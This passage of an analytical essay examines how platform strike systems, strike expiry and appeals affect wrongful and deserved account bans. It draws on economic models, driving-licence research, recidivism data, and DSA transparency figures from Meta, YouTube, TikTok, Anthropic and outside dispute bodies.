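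Those eight strikes are only the violations the platform caught. If it detects a share *d* of the offender's violations, the offender commits about 8 ÷ *d* a year, which is 16 when the platform catches half and 80 when it catches a tenth. At the 0.15% recall that YouTube reported in the EU for its moderation of users' content, the total would exceed 5,000, or nearly fifteen a day. Recall surely varies widely between kinds of content, so the last figure is an extreme case, but it shows how little a strike limit restrains someone whose violations are hard to detect.

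Careless offenders are more likely to be banned than those who keep track of their strikes. Suppose someone's strikes arrive at random, averaging six a year. With a 90-day window, the chance of a ban is about 73% within one year and about 93% within two. If strikes last a year or longer, it is about 94% within the first year. A short window therefore removes most careless offenders eventually, and its main weakness is that people who count their strikes can avoid a ban.

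Combining a longer window with a higher threshold can restrain the pacing offender more and wrongly ban fewer people. A ban at the fifth strike in a year limits the pacing offender to four strikes a year instead of eight. It also wrongly bans fewer people than the 90-day rule at every error rate in the table up to one a year, and the two rules do equally well at two a year. However, an account that offends five times in one week is banned two violations later. Companies can address this with a separate threshold for severe strikes, as Meta does.

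A different design, which Spain uses for driving licences, cancels the whole record after a period without a violation. On a platform with three strikes and a 90-day clean period, the innocent user's ten-year risk would be about 6%, double the risk under ordinary expiry, because each new mistake keeps the older ones on the record. The pacing offender would be no worse off, since they could break the rules twice in one day, wait 90 days and start again.

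### Rubinstein's rule for offences that may be accidents

A longer record with a higher threshold works better because luck evens out over time. Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979) proved a general result of this kind for cases where an authority cannot tell a deliberate offence from an accident, such as income missing from a tax return.

In the model, a person decides in each period whether to offend. A person who decides not to still offends by accident with probability α. The authority sees the offence but not the intention, and either punishes it or lets it go. If they meet only once, the authority must choose between punishing innocent people and in effect legalising the act. Both sides would be better off if the person behaved honestly and the authority were lenient, but a person who could count on leniency would offend.

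Repetition makes the better outcome possible. The authority announces that it will punish an offence only if the share of earlier periods that contained one exceeds α plus a margin:

α(t) = √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t ÷ t)

Here *t* is the number of periods so far and *k* is any number above 1. Suppose one post in a hundred breaks a rule by accident and *k* is barely above 1. The account is allowed a violation rate of up to 2.7% after 100 posts, but only 1.2% after 10,000. The authority is lenient towards a short record, which may reflect bad luck, and becomes stricter as the record gets longer and luck becomes a less plausible explanation. Under this rule the person's best strategy is never to offend deliberately, and an honest person receives only a finite number of punishments, however long the game lasts.

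The margin has to shrink at the right speed. Rubinstein notes that with a fixed margin, a pacing offender could deliberately offend at half the permitted excess and almost never be punished. With no margin, an honest person would be punished repeatedly, forever. He adds that the rule still works under imperfect detection if the authority lowers the threshold to match. If accidents happen in 1% of posts and the platform detects a fifth of them, the baseline falls to 0.2%.

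The rule differs from a strike ladder in two ways. It measures the share of a person's actions that break the rules, which Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider but none of the four published ladders measures. It also never deletes an offence, but each one gradually counts for less as the person's good conduct accumulates.

The model would be hard for a platform to copy directly. Players in the model cannot add extra periods, whereas a user could post thousands of harmless items to dilute a few threats. The model also assumes a single known accident rate, α, while real rates differ between a breaking-news channel and a knitting channel. Most importantly, the players care only about their average result over an endless future, so a few early punishments of an innocent person do not change that average. A permanent ban, however, ends the game the first time the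 authority wrongly imposes it. The result supports a long memory combined with penalties that end, which is closer to Meta's ladder for Facebook than to YouTube's three strikes.

### Driving licences with points that come back

Licence points closely resemble strikes. A driver collects points for each offence and loses the licence at a threshold, and old points expire after a set time or, in some countries, after the driver takes a course. In France, according to Service-Public's *Recovery of driving license points*, a driver who loses a single point gets it back after six months, and recovery takes longer for worse offences.

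Bourgeon and Picard's *Point-record driving licence and road safety* (2007) asks whether drivers should be able to redeem points. Its model has normal drivers, who respond to incentives, and reckless drivers, who do not. Each driver chooses between two levels of care. Fines alone are not enough because governments cap them, for example because some people can't pay and others could pay and carry on driving dangerously. The threat of losing their licence gives normal drivers a further reason to take care, and losing it takes reckless drivers off the road. The best fine in the model is the highest one allowed, for first and later offences alike.

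In the model, returning points serves partly as a screening device. A normal driver who has had some bad luck can stay clean long enough to recover the points, while a reckless driver is much less likely to. Expiry can therefore separate the two without anyone reviewing individual cases, provided the clean period is long enough for a reckless driver to fail. The model's drivers either respond to the incentives or ignore them, so it leaves out offenders who time their violations around expiry, and they would pass this test.

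*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) models drivers who can vary their care continuously. A driver close to the point limit has more to lose from the next offence, so care should increase with each new point. It should then decrease as old points near expiry, because another offence would soon matter less. The paper tests these predictions in Quebec, where points last two years.

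The data cover about 40,000 licence holders from 1983 to 1996. Up to seven points, drivers with more points were more likely to offend again, and someone with seven had about 2.65 times the risk of someone with none. Beyond seven the pattern reversed, and a driver who got two more points became about 19% less likely to offend. The record therefore identified risky drivers and, near the limit, deterred them from offending. Deleting a strike loses some of that information and some of that deterrence.

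Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, used Quebec records of almost three million drivers to measure how much deterrence is lost when points expire. The paper compares drivers with the same point total, some of whom were about to have three points expire, and counts how many offended in the following two months.

| Points before expiry | Offended after three points expired | Offended with all points still in force |
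|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

Expiry raised the offence rate by about 50% at 10 points and 80% at 14, one short of suspension. Keeping the points therefore reduced offending by roughly a third at 10 points and a little under half at 14. Chandler's abstract mistakenly reports the 50 to 80 percent increase as a reduction of the same size. Among drivers with three to six points, the effect was small and in the opposite direction. Chandler attributes this to gaps in the data on who held a licence, so the two groups may not match perfectly.

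If users behave like Quebec's drivers, letting a first strike expire barely reduces deterrence, but letting the last strike before a ban expire reduces it a lot. The effect depends on people knowing how close they are to a ban. Quebec writes to drivers once they pass seven points. TikTok keeps its threshold secret, which makes it harder for users to space out violations to avoid a ban, but also weakens the fear that restrained these drivers, except among users TikTok warns.

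### What a ban is worth when new accounts are free

Unlike a suspended driver, a banned user can often return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large online community in which strangers meet at random and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name. In each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

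If names are permanent, players need to remember only the previous round. When they cheat against whoever misbehaved in that round, almost everyone cooperates. Even if each player makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time, the community keeps at least 98% of the value of full cooperation. Players who cheat by accident are punished like any other cheat, because otherwise real cheats would claim to have made a mistake.

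This short memory can be reconciled with Rubinstein because the penalties differ. One bad round is mild enough that the community can tolerate imposing it on people who made an honest mistake. An authority should want more evidence before imposing a harsher penalty, and a permanent ban is the harshest penalty a platform has.

If players can change names freely, the scheme collapses because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Cooperation then survives only if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better when the community is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. The best achievable value is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the chance that a player leaves in a given round. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the community loses about 5% of what it could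 have had. Most of that loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

Platforms also impose dues on new accounts, such as Instagram's follower minimum for live video and YouTube's requirements for earning advertising income. A banned user who is willing to evade the ban loses only the old account's audience and has to meet these requirements again. That is almost no penalty for a spammer with a week-old account, but a large one for a creator with 300,000 subscribers. A ban is also a heavy penalty for an innocent person who obeys the rule against opening another account. Permanent bans therefore punish honest users more reliably than determined offenders, which is a strong reason to reserve them for cases where the platform is sure of the facts.

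The paper considers two remedies. The first is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude poor people who meant no harm. The second is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks who someone is and issues them one name per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't link the name to the person. Cheats could then no longer shed their records, and the dues would become unnecessary. But people banned by mistake couldn't escape their records either, so a platform that adopted such identifiers would need shorter records or better appeals.

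### When an old record stops predicting trouble

Expiry gives up information about who is risky, so it matters how quickly that information stops being useful. Criminologists have studied this because employers check job applicants' criminal records. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used records of more than 88,000 people arrested for the first time as adults in New York State in 1980. For those first arrested at 16, 18 or 20, they calculated the share of people with no new arrest so far who were arrested in each later year.

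They compared that share with the risk of arrest for everyone of the same age in the state. For people first arrested at 18, the risk fell to that of the general population after 3.8 years if the arrest was for burglary and 7.7 years if it was for robbery. Across the ages and offences they examined, this took between 3.2 and 8.5 years, and it took longest for people first arrested youngest.

The general population includes people with recent arrests, so former offenders can match its risk more easily than that of people who have never been arrested. Even after twenty years, former offenders' risk was still slightly higher than that of the never-arrested. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked when the gap became tolerable. If an employer accepts a yearly risk up to five percentage points higher, someone arrested at 18 qualifies after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent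 one. That tolerance is generous, since the yearly risk for the never-arrested was under 3% at every age.

Other data give similar figures. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway found little or no distinguishable difference in risk after about seven years among people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin. Another of their studies found that the risks become similar after six to seven years but do not match, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher, *Megan Kurlychek*. A study of Dutch conviction records suggests about ten years for young first offenders, according to an abstract published by the US National Institute of Corrections.

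Set beside these numbers, Meta's one year looks short and YouTube's 90 days tiny. The comparison is misleading, though, for several reasons:

- A criminal record informs an employer's decision about a stranger, while a strike only helps to decide the next penalty on an account that the platform can keep watching.
- Much of the decline in arrests comes from growing up, and a 17-year-old does not grow up in 90 days. This supports Discord's one-year bans for teenagers better than it supports a 90-day strike.
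- Busy users post many times a day, so three months on a platform may contain more chances to offend than years of ordinary life.
- A silent account has no violations. Counting the many reinstated Twitter accounts that never posted again as reformed would make old strikes look harmless too soon.
- Someone who moves to a new account leaves a spotless old one behind. (The New York figures have a milder version of this problem, because they miss arrests in other states.)

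The shape of the rearrest curve is more likely to carry over to platforms than the number of years. In two studies of released American prisoners that Blumstein and Nakamura cite, about two-thirds of those rearrested within three years were rearrested in the first year. If platform violations follow a similar curve over a shorter period, a strike loses most of its predictive value early, and only deterrence or catching users who take longer to reoffend can justify keeping it much longer.

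A platform could use its own logs to estimate how the risk of another strike changes over time. For each month after a strike, it would look at active accounts with no new violation so far, calculate the share that received a strike that month, and compare it with the share among active accounts of similar age and output that had never had one. It would also need people to recheck a sample of the strikes, because a classifier that misreads a creator once is likely to do so again. An innocent user's record can therefore predict further strikes very well without revealing anything about the user's conduct.

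## Appeals decided by the platforms themselves

Users who are penalised by mistake usually know it, and they can tell the platform by appealing. In the EU, Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to let users contest a decision electronically and free of charge for at least six months. Users can appeal over removed or hidden posts, closed accounts and lost advertising income. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform left it up.

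The Act, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives a penalised user two grounds for a reversal. Either the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's rules, or the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". The person who joked about kidnapping a friend for dinner could use the first ground if Meta's rule covers only real threats, and the second if it covers such words even as a joke. Article 20 does not require a platform to be lenient with someone who deserved the full penalty.

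The platform must give reasons for its answer and tell the user which outside bodies can review the case. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not take it "solely on the basis of automated means". This limit applies only to the appeal, so software can still remove the post and close the account on its own. It is less clear how much a person has to do on appeal, since supervision could mean that an employee reads every complaint or that a team oversees a program and approves its answers in batches. The wording rules out fully automated rejections, but it does not plainly rule out an employee accepting the program's suggestion within seconds.

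TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) states that content moderators decide appeals about both posts and accounts. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* says that appeals go to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision to remove the video. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives a median time of 0.9 hours for handling complaints from penalised users on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. Either a well-staffed team or software could handle complaints that quickly.

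Facebook received 3.8 million appeals against account terminations in the EU in those six months. If a person spent five minutes on each, that would take about 317,000 hours, or roughly 300 people working full time over the same period. Meta reported several thousand moderators for the EU in 2026, so it could have someone look at every one of these accounts.

An appeal does not pause the penalty, and Facebook users lose access to the whole service while they wait. Platforms may suspend the processing of complaints from people who keep filing groundless ones. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) records 40,355 such suspensions on Google Shopping in the first half of 2025. YouTube does not restrict complaints.

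### The 165 million contested decisions

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. It also reports that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. Article 20 of the Act therefore mostly protects users against company rules, and only occasionally against a company's reading of the law.

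The 30% figure covers both posts and accounts, and probably advertising disputes too. Google reported receiving 489,532 complaints about YouTube in six months, but 1.72 million about advertisements on YouTube and 1.85 million about Google Shopping. A merchant's rejected listing and the loss of somebody's only account each count as one decision, so the Commission's total can't show a banned user's chances on appeal.

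Facebook's report does separate accounts from posts. The table gives its EU figures for January to June 2025 and the three possible rates calculated from them. The last row excludes the two reasons for termination that Meta lists by name.

| Facebook, EU | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per decision | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,034 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
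| Accounts closed for "account integrity" | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 556,764 | 2.7% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Accounts closed for fraud | 320,008 | 118,244 | 42,888 | 37% | 36% | 13% |
| Accounts closed for other violations | 2.1 million | 843,511 | 261,885 | 40% | 31% | 12% |

Most of the "account integrity" terminations must have hit fake accounts whose closure nobody appealed, since Facebook can hardly have closed 106 million real people's accounts in the EU in half a year. Including them lowers the overall reversal rate to 0.8% of bans, compared with about one in eight for the 2.1 million accounts closed for other violations. Some of those appeals concern bans from an earlier period, so the match is not exact, but a few months' overlap cannot explain a difference that large.

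Meta estimates that about one in ten of the posts it removes worldwide is removed by mistake. If that also held for Facebook in the EU in early 2025, appeals reversed at most a third of the mistakes, since they restored 3.3% of removed posts. Suppose appeals also reverse a third of the wrongful strikes against the innocent user who gets half a wrongful strike a year. Her rate falls to about 0.33 a year. If strikes never expire and the third one brings a ban, her chance of losing the account within ten years falls from 88% to 65%. A short expiry period lowers that chance much more than appeals do.

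People who report posts succeed less often on appeal than people who write them. They filed 1.94 million appeals about posts that Facebook had left up, and Meta then removed 190,252 of those posts, or about 10%. These appeals can lead to new strikes for the posts' authors, and they are one of the few ways the target of a threat can influence what happens to the person who made it.

### The same result from very different overturn rates

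Facebook's rates also vary widely from one policy to another:

| Policy | Removed by software | Appeals per removal | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, such as malicious links | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 15% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
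| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Meta reversed 2.5% of removals under each of its cybersecurity and hateful conduct policies, but appeals over cybersecurity removals almost always succeeded, while appeals over hateful conduct usually failed. The success rates differed because few people contest the removal of a malicious link, and those who do tend to have a good case, whereas more than a fifth of people accused of hateful conduct dispute it.

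The joker's post falls under violence and incitement, where about one appeal in six succeeded. People made most of the original decisions under that policy, while software made most of them under the three policies where appeals succeeded most often. Software may make more mistakes that a reviewer can easily spot. A second person who reads a threat out of context may also tend to agree with the first.

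The child exploitation row matters most for single-violation bans. Meta restored 25,689 posts removed under this policy, nearly half of those appealed. The policy also covers nudity, so it can lead Meta to remove a parent's holiday photo. These figures count posts, so they don't show how many people lost an account unjustly. But they make it harder to dismiss the people who told the Oversight Board that Meta had banned them for such material when they had posted none.

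### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's first published appeal figures cover the last quarter of 2019. Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube removed 5.9 million videos that quarter, creators appealed over 109,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated 24,000 videos, or 22% of those appealed. Google's later figures, for a single quarter that was probably in the second half of 2024, show 9.1 million removals, 369,398 appeals and 46,372 reinstatements, an overturn rate of 12.6%. The lower overturn rate is not clear evidence that YouTube was making fewer mistakes, because creators were appealing about twice as often and the share of all removals reversed on appeal rose from 0.4% to 0.5%.

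These figures cover videos worldwide, not channels. Google's EU report has a category closer to account bans, which combines complaints about terminations of whole Google accounts with complaints about notices against advertisements. Google took only about 4,100 actions on such notices in the first half of 2025, so terminations must account for nearly all of the 568,273 complaints in the category. Across the category, Google reversed 40,727 decisions and upheld 525,731, an overturn rate of 7%.

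According to the same report, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764. Most of the reversals concerned advertising income. YouTube's systems often restrict a video's earnings first and let the creator request a review, and Google describes the resulting reversals as expected. A high overturn rate for these restrictions reflects how YouTube designed the process and has little bearing on a creator with two strikes.

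TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. Software detected and took down 178 million of them, almost 97%, compared with 87% in the previous quarter. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8%, about the same share as before. The overturn rate per appeal can't be calculated without the number of appeals.

Responding to an article about services that sell mass reports against other users' videos, TikTok (2026) cited its restoration rate of under 5% as data on the accuracy of its moderation. The rate would measure accuracy only if TikTok restored every video it had removed by mistake and no others. That is hard to reconcile with TikTok's other figures. It reported an error rate of 2.4% for its automated decisions in the EU in late 2025, but restored about twice that share of removals worldwide. Perhaps its software makes fewer mistakes in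 Europe, or human moderators make more than software does. TikTok may also restore some videos for reasons other than a mistake, or count too few decisions as mistakes when it calculates its error rate.

### Anthropic's account bans

Companies that sell access to AI models also ban users automatically. Anthropic uses versions of its chatbot, Claude, to watch for violations of its usage policy, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, so Article 20 does not protect all of Anthropic's customers.

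In the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Three different rates follow:

- Appeals per ban: 52,000 ÷ 1,450,000 ≈ 3.6%
- Reversals per appeal: 1,700 ÷ 52,000 ≈ 3.3%
- Reversals per ban: 1,700 ÷ 1,450,000 ≈ 0.12%, or one ban in about 850

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, the first period in its published series (Anthropic, 2025). Bans fell to 690,000 in the next half-year, Anthropic reported in August 2025. They rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its July update.

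| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

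For a year and a half, Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 700 to 850. Then bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the new bans hit innocent people. But the totals would look the same if reviewers had become more willing to reverse a ban, or better at recognising a mistaken one.

Anthropic does not break the figures down by reason for the ban. Its 2025 updates described bans for breaking its usage policy, while its 2026 updates also mention its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on which countries it serves. Someone banned for living in an unsupported country has broken a rule without doing anything harmful. If such cases made up much of the increase, a comparison with 2024 would be misleading.

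The error rate implied by these numbers depends on assumptions about appeals. If reviewers are always right, every wrongly banned user appeals and Anthropic forgives no real violations, it wrongly banned 42,000 people in the first half of 2026. If instead users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the total is about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably between the two if reviewers are always right, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. If reviewers miss mistakes, it could be above that range.

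### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Matt Koval, YouTube's creator liaison, defended the 22% reinstatement rate in 2020 by arguing that a very high rate would suggest many wrongful removals and a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes. He noted that Facebook (24.2%) and Reddit (19.2%) had similar rates. His argument seems to undercut his defense, because if high and low rates can both indicate problems, a middling rate alone can't show that moderation is working well.

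Imagine three platforms that each ban 100,000 accounts, receive 4,000 appeals and lift 800 bans. The careful platform wrongly bans 1,000 people, 80% of whom appeal, and its reviewers recognise every mistake appealed to them. The careless one wrongly bans 20,000 people. Only a tenth of them appeal, perhaps because they have heard that appeals are pointless or because opening a new account is easier, and reviewers recognise only 40% of the mistakes appealed to them. The lenient platform makes no mistakes but gives 800 people who broke its rules a second chance.

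| | Careful | Careless | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 1,000 (1%) | 20,000 (20%) | 0 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 800 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 3,200 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Mistakes corrected | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Violations forgiven | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overturn rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 200 | 19,200 | 0 |

A regulator who saw only the published totals could not tell a 1% error rate from a 20% one, even by calculating all three rates, because appeals per ban (4%) and reversals per ban (0.8%) are also the same in both cases.

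Better reviewers would make the careless platform look worse. If they recognised every mistake, they would reverse 2,000 of the 4,000 bans, and the overturn rate would rise from 20% to 50% although the platform had made no more mistakes than before. A company that cares about its published overturn rate therefore has a reason not to improve its appeals. Anthropic's threefold rise between 2025 and 2026 could be good news if it came from better reviewing.

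Platforms' reversal figures mix corrections of mistakes with other kinds of reversal. According to its Community Standards Enforcement Report, Meta restores posts that it removed incorrectly "or when circumstances change", both after appeals and on its own initiative. Its Facebook report states that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". YouTube judges appeals against channel terminations by its current rules, so some reversals reflect a change of policy. When a reviewer lifts a ban because the penalty was too harsh, the user did break a rule, but Article 20 may still require the reversal.

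Meta nonetheless uses the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, with or without an appeal, as a rough guide to the accuracy of its software. For Facebook and Instagram combined, the share was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For users' posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The gap between English and Italian is worth investigating, but it could arise because the classifiers are worse in Italian or because Italian-speaking reviewers are better at finding mistakes.

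After a mass error, there is a particular danger that reviewers will repeat the original mistake. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI suspended a large number of accounts at once, and it later reported the problem as resolved. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's user forum, one reply told a user who was still suspended that this must be frustrating, "especially if your appeal was processed before the broader fix", and that the account would probably need an individual review. An appeal decided before the fix can therefore fail even though the ban belongs to a batch that the company later reverses. Depending on how a company counts, its statistics may include the failed appeal as a correct ban and omit the bulk reversals.

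Comparing companies is harder still because each chose its own categories. The largest platforms now file their EU reports on a common template with a section on complaints, and the first were due in February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The template makes the totals easier to compare, but it can't show who didn't appeal or why a reviewer changed a decision.

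To measure the error rate, a company would have to draw a random sample of its bans, including uncontested ones, and give them to reviewers who don't know the first decision. The reviewers would record separately whether the user broke the rule and whether the penalty was too harsh. This need not cost much. If 3% of bans are mistakes, a sample of 2,000 would put the rate between about 2.3% and 3.7% with 95% confidence, assuming the reviewers are correct. Anthropic handled 199 times that number of appeals in the first half of 2026. Meta already relabels samples of removed posts to estimate its precision, and it could publish the same kind of estimate for disabled accounts.

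## Appeals decided by outside bodies

About 2.9 million of the appeals that EU Facebook users filed against bans in the first half of 2025 did not lead to a reversal. Those users could still have taken their disputes to an outside body, but very few did. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received about 14,000 requests about suspended accounts across several platforms in the ten months after it began accepting them.

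EU law created appeals to outside bodies. Meta also funds an outside panel, the Oversight Board, which ruled on a permanent ban for the first time in June 2026.

### Who can apply, and why the rulings do not bind

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes between platforms and users. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven. A user in the EU can apply to one if a platform has restricted their post or account, or has left up a post they reported. When a platform penalises someone, it must tell them they can appeal to the platform, go to one of these bodies or sue.

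Each body chooses the languages and subjects it takes on, so a banned user has to find one that fits. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened on 8 September, reviews account suspensions only if the platform acted because it considered something illegal. Appeals Centre Europe does not assess illegality but checks whether the platform followed its own rules, including any human rights exceptions. Platforms make almost all their decisions under their own rules, so this approach can help far more people. But the Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, so it cannot help someone Meta has wrongly banned for child exploitation, the mistake that many people described to the Oversight Board.

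The rulings are not binding because the Act gives these bodies no power to impose a settlement. They are certified reviewers, not courts, and the legal scholar Martin Husovec calls the result a "second opinion". Users can still sue a platform that ignores a ruling in their favour. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings. They must also publish the share of rulings they implement, and the Act lists implementation among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks they pose to society.

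Users generally pay nothing to appeal to these bodies. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the platform pays even when it wins, although Impress says platforms will pay for the decisions that go against them. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward bodies for handling many disputes rather than encouraging good decisions, as lawmakers intended. They call for empirical research on the problem. Even a small incentive of this kind is a reason to be careful with the bodies' own statistics.

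### Three overturn rates from one set of rulings

The Appeals Centre depends on platforms for evidence. Once it has checked that a dispute is within its scope, it asks the platform for the post. If the platform does not supply the material needed for review within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision for the user. Reviewers may be able to follow the user's link instead if the post is still online, but they usually have nothing to look at if the platform has deleted the post or closed the account.

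Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Reviewers who had seen the content upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times. The Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default. Three different overturn rates follow:

- Counting only reviewed cases: 1,714 ÷ 2,907 ≈ 59%
- Counting defaults as overturned: 9,092 ÷ 10,285 ≈ 88%
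- Counting reviewed reversals as a share of all decisions: 1,714 ÷ 10,285 ≈ 17%

The Centre's headline figure of 59% is based entirely on cases that somebody examined, unlike its other two figures, 17% and 88%. The 88% is the share of users who received a ruling in their favour. If the platforms had sent everything, the share of rulings in users' favour could have been anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every case that ended in a default, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

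The gap is much wider for bans than for posts. The figures below are approximate because the Centre rounds many of its totals. The number of decisions on suspended accounts is the total minus all other decisions.

| Type of dispute | Decisions | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Overturned if defaults count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a reported post | 3,200 | 2,150 | 63% | 75% |
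| Platform removed the user's post | 1,800 | 600 | 52% | 84% |
| Platform suspended the account | 5,100 | Under 150 | 35% | 98% |
| All | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% | 88% |

Suspensions have the lowest overturn rate in the table after review and the highest if defaults count. The Centre rejected two-thirds of the suspension complaints it reviewed, but when defaults are included, nearly all suspension complaints succeeded.

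The Centre's caseload is growing fast. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it could review, up from 59% earlier. A change in the mix of disputes could explain the rise even if platforms were no less accurate than before. The Centre started taking disputes about fraud in December 2025, and it overturned 80% of the first 45 decisions it reviewed in which a platform had left up a suspected scam.

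### Why so few bans get a review

The Centre began accepting cases about account suspensions in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common type of dispute. By March 2026 it had received 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It reviewed the evidence in fewer than 150 cases and overturned 35% of those suspensions, or about 50, which is roughly one for every 280 requests.

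With so few cases, chance alone could shift the 35% figure by about eight percentage points either way. The platforms also decided which cases the Centre could review by choosing whether to send the content. If they were more likely to send it when they had a good case, the true rate is higher.

Appeals Centre Europe says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content at issue in the vast majority of suspension disputes. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms say they cannot find the post, although the user has given all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Others send the text of the user's profile, which is of little use. Some platforms have argued that Article 21 does not cover the repeated sharing of possibly violating content. The Centre rejects that argument, which would put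 most strike-based bans beyond outside review.

Obstruction may not explain every gap. The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms imposed most of the eligible bans under their account policies, and some of those bans may not involve such a post. Meta, for example, can ban someone partly for belonging to a group it has removed.

Asking for the last post also limits the review of a strike-based ban. If a user deserved her final strike but Meta gave her all the earlier ones by mistake, a reviewer who sees only the final post will uphold the ban. She could dispute the earlier removals separately, but the Centre accepts disputes only about decisions from the last six months, and Meta counts strikes for a year.

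In 2025 a YouTube spokesperson told reporters that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data (The Sun Malaysia, 2025). YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and sent its first posts for review, but it still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

In one Romanian case, TikTok suspended a user over a post it considered hate speech, and the user applied to the Centre in March 2025. In May the Centre received the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok reported doing so. If TikTok had restored the account but kept the strike, the user would have remained closer to another ban.

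TikTok's strikes last only 90 days, and the Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. Someone who disputes a single strike may therefore get it removed only a few weeks before it would have expired. The Centre is much more useful against a ban, which does not expire.

A Dutch user lost the same kind of dispute after TikTok suspended them for a post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment. In both cases the reviewers asked only whether the post broke TikTok's rule. The Centre checks a platform's decision against the platform's own policies, so a user who admits the violation and wants another chance has little to gain from appealing there. If those policies allow a permanent ban, the Centre has no obvious ground for shortening it.

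### User Rights, and whether platforms comply

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reported on 8,749 proceedings in *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*. The proceedings came from all 27 EU countries and involved TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. User Rights rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute fell outside Article 21. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded.

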